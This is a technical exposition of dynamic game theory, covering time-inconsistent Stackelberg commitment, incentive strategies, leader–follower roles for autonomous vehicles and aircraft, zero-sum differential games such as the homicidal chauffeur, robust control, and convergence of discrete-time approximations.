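With two steps, the result depends on what the leader can commit to. In the open-loop Stackelberg game, the leader announces both of its actions at the start. If these add up to a, the follower's best plan leaves a final hazard of (1 + a)/3. The leader minimises its cost by choosing −1/11 at each step, and the follower responds with −3/11 each time. The final hazard is 3/11, and the leader's cost is 1/11, or about 0.091, compared with 0.120 in the open-loop Nash equilibrium.

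After the first step, the hazard is 7/11. If the leader could now choose again, it would face a one-step game starting from this hazard and choose −(1/5)(7/11) = −7/55 ≈ −0.127 instead of the −0.091 it announced.

At the start, the leader's promise to do little at the second step made the follower do more at both steps. For every unit of effort that the leader left out of its plan, the follower added a third of a unit at each step. Nothing unexpected has happened by the end of the first step, but the promise can now influence only the follower's second action, so the leader has less reason to hold back.

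This property is called time inconsistency. Hungerländer calls a set of strategies weakly time-consistent if the remaining part is still an equilibrium when all the agents have followed the strategies so far, and strongly time-consistent if this holds whatever the agents have done so far. According to de Zeeuw, an open-loop Nash equilibrium is weakly time-consistent and a feedback Nash equilibrium is strongly time-consistent, but an open-loop Stackelberg equilibrium is neither. Cruz adds that the follower has no reason to change its plan as long as the leader keeps to its own.

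If the follower trusts the announcement and the leader then changes its second action, the leader's total cost falls to 0.089, and the follower's falls from 0.223 to 0.204 because the leader helps more than it promised. But a follower who expects the change will do less at the first step. With the same first action by the leader, such a follower removes 0.220 instead of 0.273, and the leader's cost rises to 0.103. A leader is therefore worse off if others know that it can revise its plan.

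### Commitment for one step at a time

In the feedback Stackelberg game, the leader commits only to its current action, and both agents know that it will choose again at the next step. We can solve this game backwards, starting with the last step. If the hazard is x at that point, the leader's cost is x²/5 and the follower's is 8x²/25. The first step is then another one-step leader–follower game, with these as the costs of the hazard that remains after it.

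| Two steps, agent 1 leads | Agent 1's actions | Agent 2's actions | Hazard left | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Stackelberg | −0.091, −0.091 | −0.273, −0.273 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.223 |
| Feedback Stackelberg | −0.103, −0.136 | −0.217, −0.272 | 0.272 | 0.103 | 0.195 |
| Feedback Nash, for comparison | −0.154, −0.231 | −0.154, −0.231 | 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

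The leader still benefits from moving first at each stage, but it no longer gains from promising to do little in later stages. Cruz proposed reserving the name "Stackelberg equilibrium" for this stage-by-stage version, because it is the only one in which the leader has no reason to change its strategy during the game.

Time inconsistency became best known through economic policy. In 1977, four years after Simaan and Cruz had described it in differential games, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied the idea to governments. In one of their examples, a government wants to stop people building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But if people build houses there anyway, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government will pay after all. People who foresee this build there despite the announcement.

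De Zeeuw sets out their two-period model. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions d₁ and d₂, and S measures social welfare. The public's first decision depends on the policy it expects later, so d₁ = D₁(π₁, π₂), while d₂ = D₂(d₁, π₁, π₂). When the government chooses π₂ at the start, its calculation includes the term

[∂S/∂d₁ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂D₂/∂d₁)] ∂D₁/∂π₂,

which is the effect of the later policy on welfare through the public's earlier decision. In the second period, d₁ is in the past and the term disappears. The original π₂ then remains the best choice only if the term was zero to begin with.

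Kydland and Prescott concluded that optimal control is the wrong tool for economic planning when people anticipate policy. De Zeeuw thinks it is more precise to call such planning a Stackelberg game than a control problem. A government can avoid the inconsistency by working backwards, as in the feedback game, but it does better if it can bind itself to its original plan. This is the basis of the debate over whether governments should follow fixed rules or use discretion.

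### Incentive strategies

A leader can also announce a rule for responding to the follower's actions. If it can announce any such rule for the whole game, the solution is called the global Stackelberg equilibrium. Staňková and De Schutter explain that this equilibrium is hard to find directly because one cannot in general write down the follower's best response to every rule the leader might announce, so the leader has no expression to minimise.

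Başar solves the problem in reverse. In outline:

1. Find the actions û₁ and û₂ that the leader would choose if it controlled both agents.
2. Let the leader announce the rule u₁ = û₁ + S(u₂ − û₂), which adds a response to any deviation by the follower.
3. Choose S so that û₂ is the follower's best response to this rule.

If the follower complies, the second term is zero and the leader gets the outcome it wanted. The method works only if the leader can observe the follower's action, or work it out from the state, before choosing its own.

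The same method works for other target outcomes. Suppose that, in the one-step hazard game, agent 1 sees agent 2's action before acting and wants to reach the joint optimum, where both actions are −2/5. The condition on S gives S = 1, and the rule becomes u₁ = u₂, so agent 1 promises to match agent 2's action. Agent 2's cost is then (1 + 2u₂)² + u₂², which is lowest at u₂ = −2/5. Both agents have a cost of 0.20. Agent 1's cost is the same as when it was an ordinary leader, but agent 2's cost falls from 0.32 and the remaining hazard is halved.

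A selfish leader can use the method too. If agent 1 announces u₁ = 8(u₂ + 0.9), agent 2's best response is to remove 0.9 of the hazard, which leaves agent 1 with nothing to do. Agent 1's cost is then 0.01 and agent 2's is 0.82, more than the 0.50 it would incur facing the hazard alone. Agent 1 can bring its own cost arbitrarily close to zero by announcing a stronger response.

Both rules require agent 1 to do things it will not want to do. If agent 2 defied the threat and removed only 0.5, agent 1 would have to add 3.2 to the hazard. Its cost would then be about 24, compared with 0.125 if it ignored the rule and removed 0.25. The promise to match has the same weakness, since agent 1 would rather remove 0.3 once agent 2 has removed 0.4. Agent 2 should therefore believe either rule only if something holds agent 1 to it, such as an enforceable contract or software that agent 1 cannot alter during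 the game.

In games with several steps, the leader can make its response depend on past states. With this memory, many different rules can produce the same path, as in Başar's two-stage game. He calls this "a blessing" for leaders because they can choose the rule that induces the behaviour they want. He states that in linear-quadratic games with two agents who see and remember every state, the leader needs to remember only one earlier state to achieve its lowest possible cost. Several rules may do this, so a designer can pick one that is less sensitive to errors in the model.

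The leader has less control if the follower acts at the last step, because the leader cannot punish that action afterwards. Staňková and De Schutter therefore first replace the follower's last action with its best response, then look for the best outcome the leader can still enforce. In their method, the leader's rule can be discontinuous, prescribing one action if the state is exactly as planned and a punishment otherwise.

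In the two-step hazard game, this limitation does not help the follower. Suppose the leader threatens to add 1 to the hazard at the second step unless the follower removes all of it at the first. The follower's cost is 1 if it complies and at least 4/3 if it doesn't, so it complies. The remaining hazard and the leader's cost are then both zero. The global Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore the safest outcome of this game, but it depends entirely on a threat to make the hazard worse.

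### Who leads on the road?

In traffic, nobody formally announces a strategy, so engineers who model driving as a Stackelberg game have to decide which agent is the leader. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (2021) compares three choices for streets that cars and pedestrians share. Making the faster agent, the car, the leader worked better than choosing the pedestrian or choosing at random. When several cars were involved, the leader was whoever recognised the conflict first. This is evidence about how people behave around cars, and does not show that a robot car should expect them to give way.

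A driver also needs time to react, so a follower on the road may not see the leader's action before choosing its own. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) therefore assumes that the follower prepares for the worst action the leader might take and that the leader knows this, so the leader's advantage comes from the follower's caution.

We can reasonably treat a robot as a leader when the others can tell what it will do and it will not deviate from that. Often they can only infer its strategy from its past behaviour. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) calls the resulting loss to the leader the "inferability gap", and identifies games in which this gap may be large for a near-optimal strategy. Suppose that pedestrians wait for a delivery robot only if they think it yields at most 40% of the time, and that its designers want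 it to yield as often as possible without people stepping out in front of it. If everyone knew its strategy, it should yield exactly 40% of the time. But if a pedestrian judges by the last ten encounters, there is about a 37% chance that the robot yielded in at least five of them, in which case the pedestrian will step out. If the robot yields only 20% of the time, that chance falls to about 3%. A robot may therefore do better with a strategy that would be worse if everyone knew it, but that is easier to infer from its behaviour.

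Treating the robot as the leader also leaves out people's influence on it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a planner that accounts for influence in both directions. It solves a long-term game with simplified vehicle dynamics and uses the result to guide a detailed short-term plan.

Problems arise when two agents disagree about which of them leads. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) makes every driver who considers changing lanes the leader of its own game, and acknowledges that the other drivers may not respond as that driver expects. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) gives an example in which one car tries to move into another's lane. If the first car leads, it moves over and the second slows down, and if the second leads, it continues and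 the first slows down. The cars crash if each believes that it leads.

The same mismatch in the one-step hazard game gives these costs:

| | Agent 2 acts as leader | Agent 2 acts as follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts as leader** | 0.40 each; 3/5 of the hazard left | 0.20 and 0.32; 2/5 left |
| **Agent 1 acts as follower** | 0.32 and 0.20; 2/5 left | 0.20 each; 1/5 left |

When both agents act as leaders, each does too little because it relies on the other to do more. Two followers each remove 2/5, which happens to be the joint optimum. In this example, an agent unsure of its role therefore loses nothing by following. On the road, following is also safer than leading, but two followers may wait for each other indefinitely, as Kataria and colleagues' model cars did.

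Their tests also show that the role of leader did not commit a car to going first, but determined what it assumed about the other car's response. The controllers chose a new action 100 times a second, and a leader still gave way to a car that approached at a constant speed and did not respond to it. When the other car braked unexpectedly, the leader set off, while cars using the Nash or follower controller stayed where they were.

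*Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) proposes a model called Augmented Altruism and shows that it is less prone to role conflicts than earlier Stackelberg methods. In experiments with human participants, the model also explained people's decisions better than existing game-theoretic models of driving. It makes conflicts rarer but does not guarantee that two drivers will agree on who goes first.

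### Choosing the order of play

An outside authority can decide the order in which agents commit, as air traffic controllers do when several aircraft are on a collision course. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) ask which order minimises the agents' total cost. The authority chooses only the order, and each agent still plans its own path.

For a given order, the first aircraft plans as if it were alone. The second plans around the first one's path, the third around both, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that the result is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, in which no aircraft gains from a small change, if the aircraft affect one another only through collision avoidance, for which the followers take full responsibility. The leader then has no reason to change course, because it already has the path it would choose alone.

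Finding the best order is harder, because eight aircraft can go in 40,320 orders. The method, Branch and Play, builds orders one aircraft at a time. Aircraft that do not yet have a place in the order ignore one another, so the total cost of a partial order should be an underestimate. If this underestimate already exceeds the cost of the best complete order found so far, the algorithm can discard every order that begins the same way. If the paths of two unplaced aircraft do not conflict, their relative order does not matter, so the algorithm checks only one possibility.

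Hu and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each number of aircraft. They measured how long the last aircraft took to arrive and how often it took more than 55 seconds.

| Method | Four aircraft: average time | Over 55 s | Six aircraft: average time | Over 55 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, no order | 44.5 s | 36% | 50.9 s | 96% |
| Random order | 25.0 s | 0% | 33.6 s | 20% |
| First come, first served | 25.8 s | 1% | 31.8 s | 9% |
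| Branch and Play | 20.4 s | 0% | 22.2 s | 2% |

Most of the improvement over the Nash method came from having any order at all. Part of it may be due to the software, though, because the Nash method used a different planner from the three methods with an order. Those three shared a planner, so comparing them is fairer, and the choice of order mattered more as the number of aircraft grew. In one example with eight aircraft, the first-come-first-served rule forced three to turn round and leave the zone. The last aircraft arrived after 34.5 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds under Branch and Play.

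Having one agent commit first lowers total cost in some games and raises it in others. In the one-step hazard game, total cost rises whichever agent commits first. Aircraft benefit from a set order because their main problem is agreeing on who gives way.

Branch and Play is guaranteed to find the best order only if its cost estimates are exact. Hu and colleagues use a fast planner that finds only locally optimal paths, so the algorithm may occasionally discard the best order. Minimising total cost can also leave one aircraft with a long delay. Hu and colleagues note that a regulator could instead minimise the cost of the worst-off agent.

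They also tested the method on four miniature trucks at a roundabout, recalculating the order as the trucks moved. At one point, contrary to the usual traffic rules, the method made a truck give way to two others that were about to enter, so that those two did not have to wait. This worked because all the trucks received the order by radio. A human driver there would not have received it, and would probably have expected the usual rules to apply.

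## What changes when the agents' interests are fully opposed?

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. If the game has an equilibrium, an agent neither gains nor loses by announcing its equilibrium strategy in advance, whereas committing first changes the outcome of most other games. Başar explained to Zhang that a game still counts as zero-sum if the two costs add up to zero only after rescaling or shifting. For example, if agent 1's cost is J₁ and agent 2's is 5 − 3J₁, the game is zero-sum because agent 2 still wants J₁ to be as large as possible.

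### Saddle points

Let agent 1 choose a strategy u to minimise J, and let agent 2 choose a strategy w to maximise it. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a saddle point, a pair (u*, w*) such that, for every u and w,

J(u*, w) ≤ J(u*, w*) ≤ J(u, w*).

The number in the middle is the value of the game. The left-hand inequality guarantees that if agent 1 plays u*, its cost cannot exceed the value, whatever agent 2 does. Von Moll (2022), in *Skirmish-Level Tactics via Game-Theoretic Analysis*, considers this guarantee the reason saddle points are so useful.

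In a zero-sum game, if agent 1 plays its equilibrium strategy, agent 2 can't hurt it by departing from its own. Agent 1 therefore needs to know what agent 2 is able to do, but doesn't need to predict what it will do. General-sum equilibria don't offer this guarantee. In the one-step shared-hazard game, agent 1's equilibrium action gives it a loss of 2/9 if agent 2 also plays its equilibrium action, but 5/9 if agent 2 does nothing.

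The guarantee also explains Starr's observation that all the equilibria have the same value and are interchangeable. Suppose (u*, w*) and (u′, w′) are both saddle points. Then

J(u*, w*) ≤ J(u′, w*) ≤ J(u′, w′),

because u* is the best reply to w*, and w′ is the best reply to u′. Swapping the two pairs gives the same chain in the opposite direction, so all these numbers are equal. It follows that (u′, w*) is a saddle point too. Threats may still create extra equilibria, but they cannot change the value.

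Some zero-sum games have no saddle point. If a goalkeeper and a penalty taker each choose a side, whoever reveals their choice loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-agent zero-sum game with finitely many options has a saddle point if the agents may choose at random.

### One equation instead of several

A zero-sum game does not need a separate value function for each agent. One is enough, because V₂ = −V₁.

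To derive its equation, let the state follow dx/dt = f(x, u, w), and let J be the final cost K(x(T)) plus the integral of a running cost L. Dynamic programming over a short time Δ gives

V(x, t) = min over u, max over w of [LΔ + V(x + fΔ, t + Δ)].

If V is smooth, V(x + fΔ, t + Δ) is approximately V + (∂V/∂x)fΔ + (∂V/∂t)Δ. We can then subtract V from both sides, divide by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero, which leaves

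−∂V/∂t = min over u, max over w of [L + (∂V/∂x) f], with V(x, T) = K(x).

This is Isaacs's equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for one agent with a maximisation added. It assumes that the order of the minimum and maximum makes no difference, a condition examined in the next section. Isaacs, who defined differential games in a 1954 RAND memorandum, *Differential Games II*, called the underlying principle the "tenet of transition".

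Von Moll solves the equation for a simple chase. A pursuer with speed v₁ wants to catch a slower evader with speed v₂ as soon as possible, and both can turn instantly. The running cost is 1 because J is the time until capture. Since the time already elapsed does not matter, the left-hand side is zero. The solution is

V = distance / (v₁ − v₂),

and both agents should run along the line that joins them. The distance then shrinks at the rate v₁ − v₂, so V falls by 1 per second and the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. A pursuer running at 10 metres per second can therefore catch an evader who runs at 8 and starts 100 metres away within 50 seconds, whatever the evader does.

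However, the guarantee covers only the game's cost. A pursuer that always heads straight for the evader can guarantee the time of capture but not the place. Von Moll gives an example in which the evader runs at an angle and gets further than it could have if the pursuer had anticipated its course. A guard keeping an intruder away from a building would therefore have to solve a different game, even though both agents move as they do in the pursuit game.

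### An adversary that adds to the hazard

To make the hazard example zero-sum, we replace the second agent with an adversary that adds w(t) to the hazard at each step and pays 4 per unit squared. The defender minimises, and the adversary maximises,

J = x(2)² + u(0)² + u(1)² − 4[w(0)² + w(1)²].

Suppose first that both commit to plans. The slope conditions are u(t) = −x(2) for the defender and w(t) = x(2)/4 for the adversary. The final hazard therefore satisfies x(2) = 1 − 2x(2) + x(2)/2, which gives x(2) = 0.4. At each step the defender plays −0.4 and the adversary plays +0.1. The remaining hazard contributes 0.16 to the value and the defender's effort contributes 0.32, for a total of 0.48. Subtracting 0.08 for the adversary's effort gives a value of 0.40.

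Now suppose that both see the hazard before each step. If the value function at the next step is Px², solving the one-step game gives a value function with coefficient P′ at the current step, where

1/P′ = 1/P + 3/4.

Working back from P = 1 at the end gives coefficients of 1, 4/7 and 2/5, so the value from x = 1 is again 0.40. The defender's rule is to remove 2/5 of the hazard at the first step and 4/7 at the second. Against the adversary's best play, the hazard falls from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, and the defender again removes 0.4 each time.

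In the shared-hazard game, each agent did less at the first step because it expected the other to react. The defender has no such incentive here, because its opponent's action is already the worst one for the defender, so a small change in that action makes no first-order difference to J.

The plan and the rule give different costs when the adversary plays badly. If the adversary adds nothing, the plan's cost is 0.36 and the rule's is 0.344. A defender that knew there was no adversary would have a cost of 1/3, so using the rule to guard against one raises the cost by only about 3%.

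### What observation buys

The plan works only if the penalty weight on the adversary's additions to the hazard is large enough. If the defender follows a fixed plan and the adversary adds w at both steps, the final hazard rises by 2w. Its square then contains the term 4w², while the adversary's total penalty is 2w² times the penalty weight. If the weight is below 2, the adversary can make J as large as it likes by increasing w, whatever plan the defender follows.

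A defender that sees the hazard can respond to the first addition but not to the last. The last addition contributes a term w² and incurs a penalty equal to the penalty weight times w², so the feedback saddle point exists for any weight above 1. The open-loop saddle point exists only for weights above 2.

At a price of 1.5, for example, the feedback value is 0.60. The defender removes 0.6 at each step, and the adversary adds 0.4. Suppose that the defender writes down these two actions and follows them as a plan:

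| Adversary adds at each step | J if the defender follows the plan | J if the defender follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 21.76 | −17.92 |

The adversary does best against the rule by adding 0.4, but against the plan this gives it the lowest result of any pair of equal additions. The same actions are therefore part of an equilibrium only when the defender can see the hazard.

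The gap grows with the number of steps, T, because a fixed plan needs a price above T while a feedback rule needs only a price above 1. Two earlier results for linear-quadratic games are consistent with this. Sun and Yong found that the two kinds of saddle point produce the same outcome if both exist, even in games with random disturbances. Sun (2020) proved in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* that, without randomness, an open-loop saddle point implies that the Riccati equation has a solution. The hazard game shows that the reverse does not hold, since its Riccati recursion has a solution at a price of 1.5, which is too low for an open-loop saddle point.

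### Robust control

An engineer can use the same calculation when there is no real opponent. The defender's guarantee at a price of 4 is that J never exceeds 0.4x(0)². Moving the adversary's payment to the other side gives

x(2)² + u(0)² + u(1)² ≤ 0.4x(0)² + 4[w(0)² + w(1)²].

This holds for any additions w, including gusts of wind, errors in the model or unintended leaks. If the hazard starts at zero, the controller's total cost is at most four times the total squared disturbance. H-infinity control is the design of controllers that make this factor as small as possible. Başar told Zhang that the method treats the unknown inputs as the choices of a "fictitious adversary", and that it has spread from engineering to economics.

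In the hazard game, the smallest factor is 1 for a feedback rule and T for a plan with T steps. To achieve a factor of 1, the defender must remove all the hazard it sees at every step. If there is no disturbance, its cost is then 1, three times the minimum. Designers therefore usually accept a larger factor in exchange for better performance in ordinary conditions. The bound is also relative to the size of the disturbance, so a large enough disturbance can still cause a large hazard.

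### Nonlinear games

Outside the linear-quadratic case, we can usually compute only a local equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by making a small change. It would therefore be useful to know when the easier open-loop equilibria follow the same path as feedback ones. *More Information is Not Always Better*, by Gupta, Allen, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, addresses this question for two-agent zero-sum games in discrete time. The dynamics may be nonlinear, and the costs need not be convex or concave.

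The theorem states that the path of any local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. First-order conditions require slopes to be zero.

The proof concerns the constraint that an agent's feedback problem adds to its open-loop problem, which is that the opponent's later actions must follow the opponent's rule. The multiplier on this constraint measures how much the agent's cost would change if the opponent's action departed slightly from the rule. At the last step, the opponent's action is already its best one, so a slight change has no first-order effect on the opponent's cost. The agent's cost is the negative of the opponent's, so it doesn't change to first order either, and the multiplier is zero. The agents' costates one step earlier are then also equal and opposite, so the same argument applies there. Repeating the argument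 back to the start shows that all these multipliers are zero, which makes the feedback and open-loop first-order conditions the same.

This is a discrete-time counterpart of Starr's observation that the extra term in his costate equation vanishes in zero-sum games. The 2025 paper also covers limits on each agent's actions, such as a maximum steering angle. With these limits, the multiplier may be nonzero, because an opponent already steering as hard as it can might gain from steering harder. But an opponent held at its limit does not react to small changes in the state, so the effect of its reaction is still zero. This argument does not cover borderline cases in which an action is at its limit but the agent would not gain by exceeding it.

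The paper also claims that a local feedback equilibrium is a local open-loop equilibrium if it satisfies the second-order conditions, which check curvature as well as slope. The hazard game at a price of 1.5 is a counterexample. Its feedback equilibrium satisfies these conditions, but if the defender's actions are fixed at −0.6, the adversary gains by adding 0.41 at each step instead of 0.40. The same actions are therefore not a local open-loop equilibrium.

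The error comes from dropping the constraint on the opponent's reaction once its multiplier is zero. The reaction then has no first-order effect, but can still affect the curvature. In the hazard game, only the defender's reaction stops the adversary from gaining by adding more. An open-loop solver can therefore find candidate paths for a feedback equilibrium, but each candidate needs a separate curvature check for the information pattern in question.

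The theorem also applies only to two-agent games with no constraints beyond the dynamics and each agent's own action limits, so it does not cover a requirement that two vehicles keep a minimum distance apart.

### The homicidal chauffeur

The derivation of Isaacs's equation assumes the value function is smooth. His best-known example, which he posed at RAND in 1951, shows how easily that assumption fails. A driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an empty, unlimited car park. The car is faster, but it has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The driver wants to minimise the time until capture, and the pedestrian wants to maximise it or escape.

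Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, measures distances in turning radii and speeds relative to the car's. Only two numbers then matter: the pedestrian's speed v, which is below 1, and the capture radius ℓ, the distance at which the car hits the pedestrian. Let x be how far the pedestrian is to the right of the car and y how far ahead. If the car turns at a rate φ between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and the pedestrian runs at an angle ψ to the car's heading, then

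dx/dt = −φy + v sin ψ and dy/dt = −1 + φx + v cos ψ.

In Isaacs's equation, φ appears only in the term −φS, where S = y ∂V/∂x − x ∂V/∂y and V is the capture time. The driver should therefore turn hard right if S is positive and hard left if it is negative. The pedestrian should run in the direction in which V increases fastest.

The solution works backwards from capture. A pedestrian on the edge of the capture circle can run directly away from the car, so the car can hit them only if it moves towards them faster than they can run. This requires the pedestrian to be within an angle arccos v of the car's heading, where v is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. For a pedestrian half as fast as the car, the angle is 60 degrees.

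Tracing back the paths that just graze the capture circle at these two limiting angles gives two curves, called barriers, one on each side of the car. If both agents play well, neither can force the pedestrian's position across a barrier to the side it prefers. The car hits a pedestrian just inside the barrier almost at once, but a pedestrian just outside can sidestep.

If the capture radius is small, the two barriers meet in front of the car and enclose a small region. A pedestrian who starts outside it can escape forever by waiting for the car to come close and then stepping aside. *Differential Game Theory* (LaValle, 2020) compares this to a bullfighter avoiding a charging bull. With a larger capture radius, the barriers never meet, and the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position, though it may have to drive away first to make room to turn.

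Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, finds the barrier geometrically. Seen from a car that is turning hard right, the rest of the world revolves around the centre of the turn, which is one turning radius to the car's right. A pedestrian on the barrier runs at right angles to it. Together, these two motions trace an involute, the curve drawn by the end of a taut string as it winds onto a circle. The circle has radius v and the same centre as the turn.

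In the limiting case, the right-hand barrier just touches the line straight ahead of the car, and the free part of the string has length 1 there. By the time the pedestrian grazes the capture circle, a length v arcsin v has wound onto the circle. The string's line now passes through the car, which is √(1 − v²) from the point where the string leaves the circle. The end of the string is ℓ short of the car, so 1 − v arcsin v = √(1 − v²) − ℓ, or

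ℓ = v arcsin v + √(1 − v²) − 1.

For v = 1/2, this gives ℓ ≈ 0.128. A car with a turning radius of 6 metres can therefore always catch a pedestrian half as fast if its capture radius is more than about 77 centimetres. If the capture radius is smaller, the pedestrian can escape unless they start too close to the front of the car.

### Where smooth reasoning breaks down

A barrier is one kind of singular surface. Von Moll quotes Başar's definition, which covers any surface where the value function jumps or has no well-defined slope, or where the usual conditions do not determine a unique strategy. The homicidal chauffeur game has several kinds:

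| Singular line | Where it can occur | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Starting at the edge of the capture circle | The capture time jumps |
| Universal line | Straight ahead of the car | S is zero, so the rule "hard left or hard right" gives no answer, and the car drives straight |
| Dispersal line | Straight behind the car | Turning left and turning right are equally good, and the pedestrian's best direction depends on which the driver picks |
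| Equivocal line | Continuing from the end of an open barrier | The pedestrian has two equally good directions, and the driver's best steering depends on which it picks |

A universal line can also occur with one agent, where control theorists call it a singular arc, but an equivocal line requires an opponent. To stay on an equivocal line, the driver has to know what the pedestrian is doing at that moment, which the feedback pattern does not allow.

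*An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) credits Merz with discovering two further kinds, the focal line and the switch envelope. Near a switch envelope, the car should drive briefly towards the pedestrian before turning away to come round again. Merz found that the solution takes more than 20 forms, depending on v and ℓ. Von Moll notes that when such a car has no opponent and only has to reach a given point, its fastest path is always one of six types.

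The equations for the paths don't show where these lines are. Von Moll points out that someone who overlooks one may trace a path backwards through it into a region where the path is no longer optimal. The resulting strategy would be wrong even though it satisfied Isaacs's equation at every point along the path.

Singular surfaces can also undermine a strategy that looks like a saddle point. Von Moll describes a game where two pursuers chase one slower evader. When the evader is on the line between them, it has two equally good points to run to, one on each side. The pursuers should head for the same point as the evader, but they cannot see which it has chosen. If the evader stands still, the pursuers keep switching between the two points, which slows them down so much that the evader survives as long as if it had run. One proposed remedy is for the pursuers to head straight for the evader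 for a short time, until one side is clearly better.

With more agents, even the choice of whom to chase can create such surfaces. In *Dynamic Assignment Switching and Singular Surfaces in Multi-Agent Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Das, Lee and colleagues (2026) study two pursuers and two evaders. Earlier work had found a saddle point by assuming that each pursuer commits to one evader at the start. Das, Lee and colleagues drop that assumption.

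*On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* explains that barriers, the surfaces neither agent can force a way through, depend only on the dynamics and the limits on the agents' actions. Games with the same dynamics therefore share the same families of these surfaces, even if the agents' goals differ from game to game. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) computes barriers numerically for a chase between two cars that both have a minimum turning radius, and tests its software against the known analytical solution.

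The assumed limits on what the opponent can do still have to be right. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) finds that if the driver knows the pedestrian's top speed, the barrier is the same whether the pedestrian can slow down or always runs at top speed. But the barriers for two different top speeds never cross, so a driver who underestimates the pedestrian's top speed will draw the barrier in the wrong place and expect to catch pedestrians who can get away.

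## Does it matter whether time is continuous or discrete?

Isaacs's equation takes a minimum over one agent's actions and a maximum over the other's, and assumes that the order of these two operations makes no difference. In discrete time, each stage is a static game, so the rules have to specify whether the agents act simultaneously and, if they don't, which of them sees the other's action before choosing. In some games this matters less as the steps get shorter, while in others it matters just as much at every step length.

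### Who moves second

Suppose agent 1 chooses u to minimise (u − v)² and agent 2 chooses v to maximise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If agent 2 moves second, agent 1 can do no better than u = 0. Agent 2 then picks 1 or −1, and the cost is 1. If agent 1 moves second, it copies v and the cost is 0. These two numbers are the upper and lower values of the game:

upper value = min over u, max over v, of (u − v)² = 1,

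lower value = max over v, min over u, of (u − v)² = 0.

The upper value is the lowest cost that agent 1 can guarantee if its opponent sees agent 1's action before choosing its own. It is never below the lower value, and the game has a saddle point only if the two are equal.

If the agents move simultaneously, agent 2 can choose 1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin. The average cost is then u² + 1, so agent 1 cannot get it below 1. In this game, agent 2 gains as much from choosing randomly as from moving second.

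The hazard game between a defender and an adversary avoids this problem because, with a penalty weight of 4, the cost of each stage curves upwards in the defender's action and downwards in the adversary's, which ensures a saddle point. Here the cost curves upwards in both u and v, so agent 2's best choice is an extreme value of v, and which extreme depends on u.

### Shorter steps

Now let the agents play for one unit of time, divided into steps of length h. Suppose first that (u − v)² is a running cost, so each step adds h(u − v)² to the total. Moving second is worth h per step, and there are 1/h steps, so the upper and lower values of the whole game are 1 and 0 however short the steps are.

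Suppose instead that the actions move a state, x(t+h) = x(t) + h(u − v), and that the cost is the square of the final state. With one step left and x = 0, the final cost is h²(u − v)², so moving second is worth h². Even if every step added that much, the total over 1/h steps would be only h. The gap for the whole game is h², because when agent 2 moves second, it can push the state from 0 to a distance h, but agent 1 can keep the state from going any further.

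| Step length | Gap between upper and lower values, running cost | Gap with final cost only, starting from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Isaacs's condition separates the two cases. Write H = L + pf, where L is the running cost, f is the rate of change of the state, and p is any possible slope of the value function. The condition requires that, at every time and state and for every p,

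min over u, max over v, of H = max over v, min over u, of H.

In the first game, H = (u − v)², and the two sides of the condition are 1 and 0. In the second, H = pu − pv. Each agent controls its own term, so the order makes no difference and both sides are 0. Over a short step h, the value function changes by about h times H. If the two sides differ, the gap per step is proportional to h, and the total gap does not vanish as h shrinks. If they are equal and the value function is smooth, the gap per step is only of order h².

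The gap depends on how the actions combine, not on whether the cost is running or final. If we added a second state that accumulates (u − v)² and made its final value agent 1's cost, the gap would still be 1.

Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, notes that pursuit games satisfy the condition automatically, because each agent's action affects only its own movement. The homicidal chauffeur game is an example. The condition can fail if one agent interferes with the other's controls, as when a hacker can reverse a car's steering at any moment. If the hacker sees each steering command first, the driver's best option is not to steer. If the driver first sees whether the steering is reversed, it can compensate fully. Shortening the time steps does not remove this difference, because the hacker can choose again at every step.

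When the condition fails, the game can still have a value if the agents move simultaneously and randomise. *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration* proves that the values of such games converge as the stages get shorter.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In 1961, Wendell Fleming defined the value of a continuous-time game using discrete-time games. He gave one agent the advantage of moving second at every step, solved the game backwards, and let the step length go to zero. Avner Friedman later used a variant in which the agents choose a whole plan for each interval instead of a single action. Both men added random noise to prove that the limits exist.

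Souganidis (1983), in *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, proved that in games without noise, if the dynamics and costs are sufficiently regular, the upper and lower values each converge as the longest time step, h, shrinks to zero. Under Isaacs's condition, they converge to the same number. With slightly stronger assumptions, the error is at most a constant times √h.

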